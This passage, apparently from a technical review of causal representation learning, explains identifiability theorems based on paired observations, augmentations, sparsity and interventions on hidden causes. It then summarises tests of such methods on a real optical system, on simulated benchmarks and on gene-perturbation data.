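
The theorem assumes independent latent variables and a smooth, invertible mixing function. It also requires that, for each variable, two randomly drawn sets of unchanged variables have some chance of sharing only that variable. Under these assumptions, every model that fits the pairs exactly recovers the true variables, up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

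In the ball and lamp example, two learned coordinates stay the same when only the brightness changes, so they can depend only on the ball's position, z₁ and z₂. A second pair stays the same when only z₂ changes, so that pair can depend only on z₁ and z₃. The coordinate that belongs to both pairs depends on z₁ alone. If z₁ and z₂ always changed together, no overlap would separate them, and we could recover the position only as a block.

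The number of changes is often unknown and varies from pair to pair, so Locatello and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that estimates this number. The encoder gives a distribution for each latent coordinate of both images. If the two distributions for a coordinate differ by less than a cut-off, the method treats the coordinate as unchanged and replaces both distributions with their average. The cut-off is halfway between the smallest and largest differences across the pair's coordinates.

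One study compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images, using five data sets with known factors. The models trained on pairs disentangled the factors better, and did best when few factors changed between the images in a pair. Training on pairs also largely solved the problem of choosing a good model without labels, because models with a low reconstruction error on pairs tended to do better on later tasks.

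However, the researchers generated the pairs from the known factors according to their own model, so the experiment does not show how often natural pairs fit that model. The rule for counting changes is certain to be right if the encoder is already disentangled, but there is no general proof that it works before then. Incorrect side information can also do harm, as when an older method that was given information about one changed factor got worse because others had changed too. Sparse shift autoencoders, described in a later section, apply the idea of pairs with few differences to language models.

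### Augmentations and the unchanged block

Many image models learn from pairs of images that researchers make themselves. In self-supervised learning with data augmentation, a program crops, flips or recolours a picture, and a network learns to give both versions similar representations. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked what such a network recovers.

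Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the latent variables into content c, which no augmentation changes, and style s, parts of which any augmentation may change. Content is therefore the same in both examples of a pair, whereas in the pairs of Locatello and colleagues every variable has some chance of changing. With this stricter condition, von Kügelgen and colleagues don't have to assume that the latent variables are independent. Content may cause style, but style may not cause content, because changing the style would then change the content. Their setup therefore allows the lamp with its sensor. If the augmentations alter only the brightness, the ball's position is content and the brightness is style.

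Training can provably recover the content block up to an invertible map. In one version of the result, the encoder gives two versions of an image the same representation while keeping the representations of different images spread out. If an output depended on style, some augmentation would change it, and the two representations would differ. A constant output would be the same for both versions, but it would not spread different images out. Popular contrastive methods approximately optimise both goals by pulling together the representations of two versions of one image and pushing apart those of different images.

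The theorem does not separate the variables inside the block, because any invertible function of the content is also unchanged by the augmentations. A network could represent the ball's position by its distance and angle from a corner of the table, or by any other pair of numbers that determines it, and agreement between versions would not show which pair is right.

The augmentations also determine what counts as content. If cropping shifts the ball within the frame, position becomes style and the network may discard it. A nuisance that no augmentation changes, such as a scratch on the lens, counts as content and remains in the block. Von Kügelgen and colleagues created a data set of rendered 3D objects, with known causal relations among the latent variables, to test which properties common augmentations leave unchanged.

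### Sparse dependence on actions and the past

If an action affects only a few latent variables, we can use that sparsity to find the right coordinates. Suppose a lever moves the ball across the table and a dial changes the lamp. The graph from actions to true variables has two edges. If we rotate the two variables by 45 degrees, each action affects both new coordinates, and the graph has four edges. A learner that minimizes the number of edges will therefore select the true variables over the rotated ones.

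*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) proves a theorem based on this idea. It assumes that the latent variables at each moment are independent of one another given earlier latent variables and observed actions. If the influences of those earlier variables and actions vary enough, the latent variables are identifiable up to an affine map, by the argument behind iVAE. The theorem considers only models that fit the data exactly and whose causal graph has no more edges than the true one. Under further conditions on the strength and variety of the influences, the graph determines which entries of the affine map must be zero.

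For actions alone, the rule is simple. The true variable zᵢ does not depend on the learned variable ẑⱼ if some action affects zᵢ but not zⱼ. Applied to the ball and lamp, it gives the following results:

| Variables that each action affects | What the learned variables separate |
|---|---|
| One action: z₁, z₂ and z₃ | Nothing; all three may stay mixed |
| One action: z₁ and z₂. Another: z₃ | Brightness from position; the two position coordinates may stay mixed |
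| The same two actions, and a third: z₁ | One learned variable follows z₁ alone and another z₃ alone; the remaining one may still mix z₁ and z₂ |
| Three actions: z₁ and z₂; z₁ and z₃; z₂ and z₃ | All three variables |

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien call the intermediate cases partial disentanglement. The last row shows that variables can be fully separable even if no action affects just one of them. An earlier version of the theory covered only graphs that allow full separation. For actions alone, it requires that zᵢ be the only variable affected by all the actions that affect zᵢ, which resembles the overlap condition for pairs.

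Sparse dependence over time works similarly. If each variable depends only on its own past, its history can distinguish it from the others. A coordinate that blends position and brightness would depend on the pasts of both. The theory does not guarantee complete separation when every variable influences every other, because the dependencies among the true variables are then no sparser than those among blended coordinates.

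Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, removed the exponential-family assumption and covered arbitrary graphs, provided that latent variables do not affect each other within a single time step. If a sensor adjusts the lamp when the ball moves, this condition holds only if the lamp changes in a later frame, so it may depend on the camera's frame rate. The theory also covers interventions that affect an unknown set of latent variables. They tested their method on synthetic data only.

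### Sparse effects on the observations

Sparsity can also describe which observed features each latent variable affects. In a linear model of gene activity, for example, each latent variable might be a biological process that influences a limited group of genes. Moran and Aragam describe the anchor feature assumption, which requires each latent variable to have at least two observed features that depend on it alone. A rotation would make those features depend on several latent variables, violating the assumption even if the variables are Gaussian. Under additional conditions, we can find the anchors from the covariances, so we don't need to know them in advance.

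For nonlinear mixing, we can look for sparsity in the Jacobian, whose columns show how each pixel responds to a small change in one latent variable. If a learned coordinate blends two true variables, its column is a weighted sum of their columns and usually has more nonzero entries than either. Moran and others used a sparse decoder to prove identifiability for variational autoencoders in 2021, and Zheng and others proved identifiability results for nonlinear ICA using sparse Jacobians. Sparse autoencoders use a different kind of sparsity, in which few coefficients are active at a time but each may affect every observed variable.

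*Mechanistic Independence* brings several such results into one framework that allows factors to be dependent. A factor may consist of several variables, such as an object's position and colour, and the theorems then recover it as a block. The main conditions differ in how much two factors' effects may overlap:

| Condition on the effects of different factors | Where it fails in images |
|---|---|
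| No pixel responds to more than one factor | Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
| The effects of the factors add up | Usually the same cases, though it allows transparency if colours add exactly |
| Affected pixels may overlap, but neither factor's set contains the other's | An object visible only through its reflection |
| Any blending of factors increases the number of nonzero entries in the Jacobian | Possibly when objects with one variable each share more than half of their affected pixels |

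The limit of one half follows from counting pixels. Suppose two balls can each move in one direction, each movement affects ten pixels, and three pixels respond to both. Each column of the true Jacobian then has ten nonzero entries. A blend of the two columns has between 14 and 17, depending on how many of the shared pixels cancel, so it is always less sparse than a true column. With six shared pixels, perfect cancellation would leave eight nonzero entries, and the blended column could be sparser than a true one.

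The ball and lamp meet none of the conditions in the table if the lamp lights the whole picture. Every pixel that responds to the ball also responds to the lamp, so we can add some of the ball's column to the lamp's without creating a new nonzero entry. This scene did satisfy the orthogonality condition in the previous section, but that condition is not enough by itself.

These conditions are also hard to use in training. Nobody has an efficient way to optimise the number of nonzero entries directly, so *Mechanistic Independence* penalised a smoother measure of how often different factors affect the same observation. On synthetic data, this worked when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

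### Assumptions and evidence for them

For most of these theorems, the central assumption concerns variables that nobody observes. A researcher can often check part of it from the data or from the way they were collected:

| Assumption | Data needed | What is recovered | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables are independent given u, and their distributions change with u in enough different ways | Observations labelled with time, class or another auxiliary variable, with at least nk + 1 values | Each variable up to order and an invertible function; only the affine class for Gaussians with changing means alone | Partly. We can count the values of u, and a model that cannot fit all of them is wrong, but a good fit does not prove independence |
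| Latent variables are independent, and a known number of them change between paired observations | Pairs in which different subsets change | Each variable up to order and an invertible function | In a controlled experiment, yes. In found pairs, the number of changes is itself an estimate |
| Augmentations leave content unchanged and alter every part of style at least sometimes | An original and an altered version of each observation | The content block, up to an invertible map | Partly. We know the alteration to the pixels but have to judge what it does to the hidden content |
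| Few latent variables depend on each action or past variable, and none affect each other within a time step | Sequences, with recorded actions if the theorem uses them | Individual variables or mixed groups, depending on the graph | Only indirectly. We can count edges in the learned graph but not in the true one |
| Latent variables affect sufficiently different sets of observations | Single observations, with enough variation in the latent variables | Individual variables or blocks | Sometimes, from knowledge of how the data arise. The learned Jacobian alone does not reveal the true one |

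## What do interventions on hidden causes add?

Several theorems in the previous section assume that latent variables don't affect one another within a single observation. A lamp with a sensor breaks this assumption, because its brightness depends on the ball's position in the same photograph. We can still recover such variables from data collected in several environments, each with one causal mechanism changed. How much we recover depends on whether the change cuts a variable off from its causes or only alters how it responds to them.

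### Why independence no longer helps

To keep the matrices small, suppose that only the ball's position across the table and the lamp's brightness vary, and write z₂ for the brightness. The sensor brightens the lamp as the ball moves:

z₁ := u₁, z₂ := z₁ + u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and u₂ is flicker in the power supply. A method that looks for independent coordinates will return position and flicker, u₂ = z₂ − z₁, rather than position and brightness. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) show in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that observational data from a linear causal model always allow a solution like this, with each variable replaced by its noise.

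A second environment helps because a causal model consists of separate mechanisms. The joint density of position and brightness is p(z₁)p(z₂ | z₁). If somebody changes only how the lamp works, the first factor stays the same, and so does the mixing function. Both cancel when we compare the density of a photograph x in the new environment, p′, with its density in the old one:

log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(z₂ | z₁) − log p(z₂ | z₁)

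With more variables, the difference still depends only on the variable whose mechanism changed and its direct causes. The comparison therefore isolates a small part of the causal model, though not always a single variable.

### A steadier power supply

The precision matrix Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and it contains the coefficients of a Gaussian's log density. In the example, −2 log p(z) equals z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)² plus a constant. Multiplying out the squares gives

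Θ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

Now install a steadier power supply, which cuts the variance of the flicker from 1 to 1/4. The second square is then multiplied by 4, and the precision matrix becomes [[5, −4], [−4, 4]]. The change is

Θ′ − Θ = [[3, −3], [−3, 3]] = 3 (−1, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1)

This matrix has rank one because it is a multiple of the outer product of the vector (−1, 1) with itself. That vector stands for z₂ − z₁, so the comparison gives us the flicker, not the brightness, even though the lamp is what changed. If we observe a linear mixture x = Gz, the change in the precision matrix of x still gives the flicker, as a weighted sum of the observed values.

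A third environment that changes only the noise in the ball's position is not enough to determine the causal model. Cutting the variance of that noise to 1/4 changes the original precision matrix by 3 (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0), which identifies z₁. We now know z₁ and z₂ − z₁, but a model in which these two variables have no causal connection fits all three environments exactly.

Squires and colleagues use the same example, with signs and labels changed, to show why their theorems exclude such interventions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) calls them pure noise interventions. These interventions change the mean or variance of a variable's noise but not how the variable depends on its causes.

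### Disconnecting the sensor or adjusting it

A perfect intervention avoids this problem. Suppose somebody disconnects the sensor, so that the brightness becomes independent noise with variance 1/4. The quadratic part of −2 log p′(z) is now z₁² + 4z₂², and the precision matrix has changed by

4 (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1) − (−1, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1) = [[−1, 1], [1, 3]]

The first term comes from the new mechanism, which involves brightness alone, and the second comes from the old one. Together they have rank two. Squires and colleagues prove that, except in pure noise interventions, the change has rank one if the target has no causes and rank two if it has any. A rank of two therefore means that something affected the lamp before the intervention.

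Suppose we have already recovered z₁ from an intervention on the ball and now want to recover the brightness, z₂. Up to scale, every remaining candidate has the form z₂ + cz₁. Disconnecting the sensor is a perfect intervention, so it makes z₂ independent of its former cause, z₁. The covariance between a candidate and z₁ is then c times the variance of z₁. The correct candidate must also be independent of z₁, so c must be 0.

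A soft intervention gives no such condition. Suppose somebody makes the sensor half as sensitive, so that z₂ = z₁/2 + u₂. The candidate z₂ + cz₁ equals (1 + c)z₁ + u₂ before the change and (1/2 + c)z₁ + u₂ afterwards. Both are acceptable equations for a variable that depends on z₁, so we can't determine c. If c = −1/2, the candidate even looks like the target of a perfect intervention. The change in the precision matrix still has rank two, so we learn that the ball affects something about the lamp, but we can't tell which candidate is the brightness.

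With three variables, the graph can be ambiguous too. Suppose the ball affects the lamp and the lamp affects the camera's automatic exposure. Squires and colleagues show that soft interventions on all three may not determine whether the ball also affects the exposure directly. The interventions determine only the ancestral order, meaning which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly.

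### One perfect intervention on each variable

The main theorem of Squires and colleagues covers a linear causal model of latent variables with a linear mixing function that loses no information. The learner has data from an observational environment and from others that each change the mechanism of one latent variable. If there is a perfect intervention on each variable, the covariances determine the latent variables, the graph, the intervention targets and the coefficients, up to the order and scale of the variables. If the interventions are soft, but not pure noise, the covariances determine the ancestral order.

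Their proof provides a procedure:

1. Subtract the observational precision matrix from each of the others. A difference of rank one belongs to a variable without causes, and its single direction gives that variable.
2. Remove the directions already found from the remaining differences. A difference that now has rank one belongs to a variable whose causes we have already found.
3. Repeat this until every variable has a place in the order.
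4. Use the perfect interventions to remove any earlier variables still mixed into the later ones, as in the calculation of c.

The learner need not know the number of latent variables in advance, because it equals the rank of each environment's precision matrix. For typical coefficients, the learner can also use the ranks of the differences between these matrices to identify which environment is observational and which environments share a target.

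Squires and colleagues also prove that d interventions are necessary in the worst case. For example, if we intervene only on the ball, the model with position and flicker fits both environments, so we can't tell whether the ball affects the lamp. But a perfect intervention on the lamp alone would identify the target and the graph, although preliminary computations suggest that it would leave the coefficients undetermined. If the variables were directly observed, d − 1 interventions would be enough to find the graph even in the worst case, so recovering the variables as well requires one more.

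These results assume that the covariances are known exactly. In simulations with five latent and ten observed variables, the finite-sample method's errors fell as the number of samples per environment rose from 2,500 to 250,000. Squires and colleagues ran another simulation with coefficients from a model they had fitted to gene activity. Because these coefficients were smaller, the researchers used between one million and 100 million samples, far more than most experiments could supply.

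Two extensions relax other parts of the theorem. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, allow more latent than observed variables, as in superposition. They again find that one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough, and that some models cannot be recovered with fewer. Their method uses higher-order cumulants, which are statistics beyond means and covariances. These are zero for Gaussian variables, so the method needs non-Gaussian ones. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) covers perfect interventions that change several variables at once, which may be more realistic for a drug or an edit to a neural network. It still assumes linear mixing, and it relies on each intervention affecting few of the true variables but many of the variables formed by blending them.

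### Nonlinear mixing

Photographs are not linear functions of position and brightness. If we allow a more general mixing function, we need to assume more about the interventions or the latent variables.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses do-interventions, which are perfect interventions that fix a variable at one value. It assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial and requires the learned decoder to be a polynomial of the same degree. Each learned coordinate ẑ must then be an affine function of the true variables z, meaning a linear function plus a constant. For example, with polynomials of degree two, if ẑ were a quadratic function of z, then ẑ² would have degree four, but the observations contain no terms above degree two.

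A do-intervention then lets us identify a single variable. Suppose we have photographs in which the lamp's brightness is fixed at 5, and we require one learned coordinate to be constant across them. By the first step, this coordinate is a weighted sum of position and brightness plus a constant. The position still varies, so its weight must be zero, and the coordinate is the brightness up to shift and scale. The learner doesn't have to know which variable was fixed or at what value. We assume nothing about the causal graph, only that the variables have room to vary.

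Ahuja and colleagues simulated causally related variables mixed by polynomials, with one do-intervention on each variable. Reconstruction alone gave average correlations between true and recovered variables of 0.67 to 0.80. Also requiring a constant coordinate raised them to at least 0.95. For smooth mixing functions that are not polynomials, they prove only approximate recovery, and only if each variable has been fixed at enough different values. This fits their experiment with images of two balls, where the average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.43 with one intervention per variable, between 0.77 and 0.88 with five, and about the same with nine.

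Buchholz and colleagues instead restrict the latent variables to a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, but allow the mixing function to be any smooth function that never maps different latent values to the same observation. The observational data set is labeled as such, but the variable targeted by each intervention is unknown. The data also include no matched pairs of observations from before and after an intervention.

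The log density ratio between an intervened environment and the observational one is then a quadratic function of the latent variables, however complicated the mixing is. For the steadier power supply, it equals −(3/2)(z₂ − z₁)² plus a constant, so a classifier trained to tell the two environments apart has to compute the square of the flicker. Buchholz and colleagues use such comparisons to prove that one intervention per variable determines the variables up to a common invertible linear map, even for pure noise interventions. The remaining problem is linear, so the earlier results apply. Perfect interventions determine the variables up to order and scale, while soft ones determine only the ancestral order. They also show that fewer than d interventions are not enough under their assumptions.

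In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) keep the mixing linear but allow nonlinear causal mechanisms, such as small neural networks. Their method uses the score, the gradient of the log density. An intervention changes the score only in the coordinates of the target and its direct causes. Coordinate systems that mix the hidden causes usually spread this change over more coordinates, so they look for the transformation that makes the scores vary least across environments. With perfect interventions, this recovers the linear transformation up to scaling, together with a valid causal order.

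They need conditions on how an intervention affects the score. For example, changing the power supply affects the score in both coordinates if we use position and brightness, but in only one if we use position and flicker. Without such conditions, a search for the smallest variation would select flicker rather than brightness.

### Two interventions on the same variable

If both the causal mechanisms and the mixing function are unrestricted, comparison with observational data becomes hard to interpret. A perfect intervention on the lamp gives

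log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(z₂) − log p(z₂ | z₁)

which still depends on the ball's position through the old mechanism. Suppose we have a second perfect intervention on the lamp, with a different distribution of brightness p″. Comparing the two intervened environments gives

log p′(x) − log p″(x) = log p′(z₂) − log p″(z₂)

The ball's position drops out of the comparison because neither environment has a working sensor. If the two distributions differ enough, the comparison separates brightness from position without assuming that anything is linear or Gaussian.

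Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that a pair of different perfect interventions on each latent variable is enough to recover the causal graph and the variables, up to the variables' order and an invertible function of each. This holds for any number of variables, and the learner does not need to know which variable each pair targets. With only two latent variables, observational data and one perfect intervention on each are enough for the same result, subject to a condition that excludes special coincidences. The strengths of the causal influences are the same in every equivalent solution, so conclusions about them do not depend on the arbitrary units of the learned variables.

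These results show that two interventions per variable are sufficient, but not that two are necessary in general. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) extends the score method from linear to general transformations. Related work by the same group also uses two sufficiently different interventions per variable.

Recovering only the latent graph may require less data. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable determines the latent graph in models where hidden variables produce observed measurements. The result doesn't assume linear or Gaussian variables, or that the number of hidden variables is known.

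### Pairs before and after an intervention

The data sets discussed so far contain separate samples from each environment. We get more information by photographing the same scene just before and just after an intervention. In the pairs from the previous section, a few variables changed and the rest kept their values. If the variables are causally related, one intervention can change several of them. For example, moving the ball also makes the sensor brighten the lamp.

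*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs can identify the causal variables even when the interventions are random and their targets are unknown. Each intervention acts on one variable, and noise that it does not affect stays the same within the pair. According to *Diffusion Based Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the pairs determine the variables and mechanisms up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each variable. The theorem assumes that each variable is an invertible function of its own noise once its causes are fixed.

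Brehmer and colleagues built a variational autoencoder on this basis and reported that it found the causal variables and structure in simple images, including simulated robotic manipulation. Before-and-after pairs are available only in some fields. A robot can photograph a table before and after it acts, but biologists usually destroy a cell when they measure its gene activity, so they can't measure it again.

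The main theorems restrict different things. In the table, "smooth and invertible" means that the observations determine the latent variables, though the numbers of observed and latent variables may differ.

| Theorem | Latent causal model | Mixing function | Data | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to order and scale, and the graph |
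| Same | Linear | Linear | The same with soft interventions, none of them pure noise | Ancestral order |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any, if the variables have room to vary | Polynomial | Observational data and one do-intervention per variable | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
| Same | Any, with further conditions on the range of values | Smooth and invertible | Observational data and several do-interventions per variable | Approximately, each variable up to an invertible function |
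| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear with Gaussian noise | Smooth and invertible | Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to order and scale, and the graph |
| Same | Linear with Gaussian noise | Smooth and invertible | The same with soft interventions, none of them pure noise | Variables up to a common linear map, and the ancestral order |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear or nonlinear, with conditions on score changes | Linear | Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to scale, and a valid causal order |
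| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Unrestricted, two variables | Smooth and invertible | Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | Each variable up to order and an invertible function, and the graph |
| Same | Unrestricted, any number of variables | Smooth and invertible | Two different perfect interventions per variable | Each variable up to order and an invertible function, and the graph |
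| Brehmer and colleagues | Each variable an invertible function of its noise, given its causes | Smooth and invertible | Pairs before and after an intervention on one unknown variable | Variables and mechanisms up to order and an invertible function of each variable |

### Invariance without intervention

Some of these proofs use less causal information than their names suggest. Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem on do-interventions also applies if we select photographs with the same lamp brightness from the observational data, without intervening on the lamp. They also prove that, with polynomial mixing, observational data are sufficient if each variable's range does not depend on the values of the others. The variables may still be correlated. For example, the lamp may usually be brighter when the ball is on the right, as long as every brightness remains possible at every position.

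Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) generalize this observation in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, arguing that many methods identify latent variables from something that stays the same across known groups of data. It may be the exact value of a variable shared by a pair of photographs, or a distribution shared across environments. For example, an intervention on the lamp leaves the distribution of the ball's position unchanged, because the lamp does not affect the position.

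Their theorem requires the selected coordinates of a representation to have the known invariance and to retain all information about the latent variables to which the invariance applies. These coordinates then recover that block of variables up to an invertible map. The invariance also has to fail for any function that depends on a variable outside the block, since otherwise a representation that mixes in outside variables could meet the same requirements. Variables outside the block generally remain unidentified. If several invariances apply to different blocks, they can separate individual variables, much as overlapping pairs did in the previous section. Yao and colleagues present about 30 earlier results as special cases.

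They tested the idea with an operation they call a "nintervention", which resembles an intervention statistically but makes no causal sense. Suppose the ball's position affects the lamp, and the lamp's brightness moves the needle of a light meter. A nintervention replaces the brightness with an unrelated value, while the needle keeps responding to the old brightness. The distributions of the ball's and the needle's positions stay the same.

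In a simulation with three such variables, Yao and colleagues trained an autoencoder to keep the distribution of two learned coordinates the same across environments. The learned block predicted the first and third variables with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect prediction, but the replaced variable with a score of only 0.07. The method therefore did not need a genuine intervention to find the invariant block. But it did not separate the two variables within the block, and the test used only one small causal graph.

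In the same paper, Yao and colleagues make the stronger claim that one soft intervention per variable can identify each variable up to an invertible function, even with unrestricted mechanisms and mixing, if we know the targets' causal order. This appears to conflict with the results of Squires and colleagues and of Buchholz and colleagues. After the adjustment to the sensor, z₂ + cz₁ still fits for any c, even if we know that the ball comes before the lamp. The claim can hold only if the condition that invariance must fail for every blended function excludes such cases, in which case the claim does not cover the linear Gaussian model.

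### What causal assumptions still contribute

Yao and colleagues do not claim that the graph can be found without causal assumptions. Even if we know each variable separately, invariance alone may not be enough to determine which variable affects which. Two different perfect interventions per variable can determine the graph, whereas soft interventions generally give only the ancestral order. We can instead assume a form for the mechanisms. If each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the graph is usually identifiable from the joint distribution, even if we know each variable only up to an invertible function. The linear Gaussian model is an exception.

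Causal knowledge can also give us a reason to expect an invariance. The theorem of Yao and colleagues requires the learner to know which groups of data share an invariance. If we know that a new power supply affects only the lamp, we can infer that the distribution of the ball's position will stay the same. Without such knowledge, we need another reason to believe this, because we cannot observe the latent distribution.

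The graph matters most for predicting interventions that nobody has tried. The steadier power supply left us with two models. In one, a sensor links the ball to the lamp, and in the other, position and flicker are unrelated. The models agree on every photograph in the observed environments, and in both, position keeps the same distribution when the power supply changes. But only the first model includes the sensor, so only that model can predict what happens when somebody disconnects it. To choose between them, we need an assumption about the causal mechanism or data from an environment where the sensor is disconnected.

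## Do the methods recover known causes from real measurements?

Researchers have tested most methods for causal representation learning on data simulated to fit the methods' assumptions. Such tests can reveal errors in the mathematics or the code, but they can't show whether real measurements come close enough to the assumptions. Checking this requires a physical system with known causes. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on such a system, an optical experiment, and none consistently recovered the causes.

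### A light tunnel with known settings

The apparatus is a closed tunnel with a coloured light source at one end. The light reaches a camera after passing through two rotating polarizers, which are filters that transmit light vibrating in one direction. A computer controls five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. These settings are the latent variables, and the researchers know their values for every image. Sensors also record the light intensity at several points, the current drawn by the light source, and the polarizer angles.

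The mixing function follows simple physics. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, except where the camera is overexposed. The polarizers transmit a fraction of the light proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where β₀ accounts for the light that leaks through even when they are at right angles. This fraction depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarizers by 10 degrees in the same direction leaves it unchanged. But reflections from the polarizer frames create a halo around the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on labeled images and confirmed that the images contain enough information to recover the five settings. The network predicted the settings in new images with an R² of 0.976.

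These images contain noise, unlike most simulated ones. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds measurement errors, and the polarizers change how strong the flicker is relative to those errors, so the same settings can produce slightly different images. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator that turns the same settings into noiseless images and sensor readings.

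The researchers drew the settings from causal models they had programmed, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about how natural causes affect each other. They note that only failure is really informative here, since a method that works in this simple tunnel may still fail elsewhere.

### Three methods in the tunnel

The first method, a contrastive one by Buchholz and colleagues, compares observational data with data from interventions. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one observational and five in which the mean of one setting had shifted. The second, a multiview method, looks for causes shared by different types of measurement. The third, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images labelled with the setting, if any, that somebody changed at each step.

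The table gives averages over five random starting points for the two methods with summary scores:

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation between true and learned variables (best is 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph (best is 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² between each setting and the coordinates assigned to it (best is 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
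| CITRIS: largest R² between a setting and coordinates not assigned to it (best is 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method nearly recovered the graph from the simulated images. A score of 2 means one edge was misplaced or reversed, because a reversed edge counts as two errors and the researchers kept as many edges as the true graph has. On real images, the graph the method returned varied greatly with the starting point.

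A low correlation score would not contradict the theorem if the interventions shifted only the mean of a variable's noise. Those would be pure noise interventions, for which the theorem guarantees recovery of the variables only up to a common linear map. But this can't explain the large difference between the correlation scores of 0.891 and 0.285, because the settings and interventions were the same for the real and simulated images.

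The multiview method recovered the three colours from images paired with readings of current and light intensity. This worked even though different colour settings can produce similar readings, which violates an assumption of the method's theorem. When images were paired with readings from an angle sensor, the method failed to recover the angle, although the sensor measures it almost perfectly. The part of the model that processed images had not learned to extract the angle, while the part that processed sensor readings had learned to pass it on. The method did no better at recovering the angles from the simulated data.

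CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. In the original experiments, its developers selected models using a score that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because nobody would have those factors in a real application, and they found no sign that including it would have changed the outcome.

### Wrong assumptions and failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions or because training doesn't find the solution the theorem describes. Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure to a violated assumption. The method assumes noiseless mixing, and it worked on noiseless simulated images. They suggest that noise makes the effects of interventions too hard to detect. This is plausible, but the simulated images may also lack other details of the real ones, so adding noise to the simulated images would be a more direct test.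 Buchholz and colleagues had left the method's robustness and sample requirements to future work.

The multiview method's results for the angles suggest a training problem, because the same image network could represent the angles: when trained with labels, it predicted them with an R² of 0.993. Gamella and colleagues think that wrong assumptions and training problems probably both contributed to the failures of the multiview method and CITRIS. They searched over many training settings, reproduced experiments from the original papers, and consulted some of the methods' developers, but could not rule out that a different network architecture or more data would have helped.

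In their original abstract, Gamella and colleagues described the tunnel as a system on which the methods were expected to work. In the corrected version, they claim only that the tunnel satisfies the basic problem setup, and they report that the methods fail to recover the causes "consistently". The weaker wording is fairer to the theorems. A theorem about noiseless mixing does not cover noisy images, so the contrastive method's failure shows the limits of the theorem's scope without disproving it.

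### Realistic simulations

Simulations can also test methods when their assumptions don't hold. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos with known causes, covering human figures, physical processes, robots and traffic. The researchers designed the scenes to look realistic rather than to satisfy any particular theorem.

On three sets of images, including one of a cylinder compressing a spring, a network trained with labels reached an average correlation of 0.99 with the true variables. Four methods trained without labels averaged between 0.26 and 0.58. Three of them scored much better on whole blocks of variables, with average R² scores between 0.84 and 0.97. The theorems for two of those three guarantee recovery only of blocks, which makes their low correlations less disappointing. On two sets of videos, five methods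 for temporal data, including time-contrastive learning and iVAE, had correlations between 0.17 and 0.25.

The best method for single variables relies on changes in their distributions across known groups of images. If n variables change between groups, its theorem requires at least 2n + 1 groups. The benchmark had four, enough for only one changing variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough groups, the correlation rose clearly, so in this case the theorem was a correct guide to what data to collect. The group labels also need to be right. In another test, using fewer groups lowered the scores slightly, while incorrect labels produced an R² of −6.77, far worse than always guessing the average.

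*CausalVerse* still lacks sensor noise, and its causal graphs are hand-designed. Researchers continue to use it because, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes, the true causes behind real images are hard to obtain.

Some methods have also succeeded on rendered images. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses images of a seesaw and a hidden ball, with four yes-or-no variables that record events such as the ball becoming visible. From 10,000 images, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels, the method recovered the causal graph of the four variables exactly. However, the scene was small, and its designers had chosen variables of the kind the method assumes.

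### Gene perturbations

Biologists can perform many real interventions. In Perturb-seq experiments, they use CRISPR gene editing to disable, weaken or activate chosen genes, then measure the activity of many genes in individual cells. Moran and Aragam suggest that the latent variables behind such data could be gene programs, groups of genes whose activity changes together. Each perturbation then provides another environment. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) calls these data an ideal testbed but warns that they are difficult to model because they cover so many genes at once.

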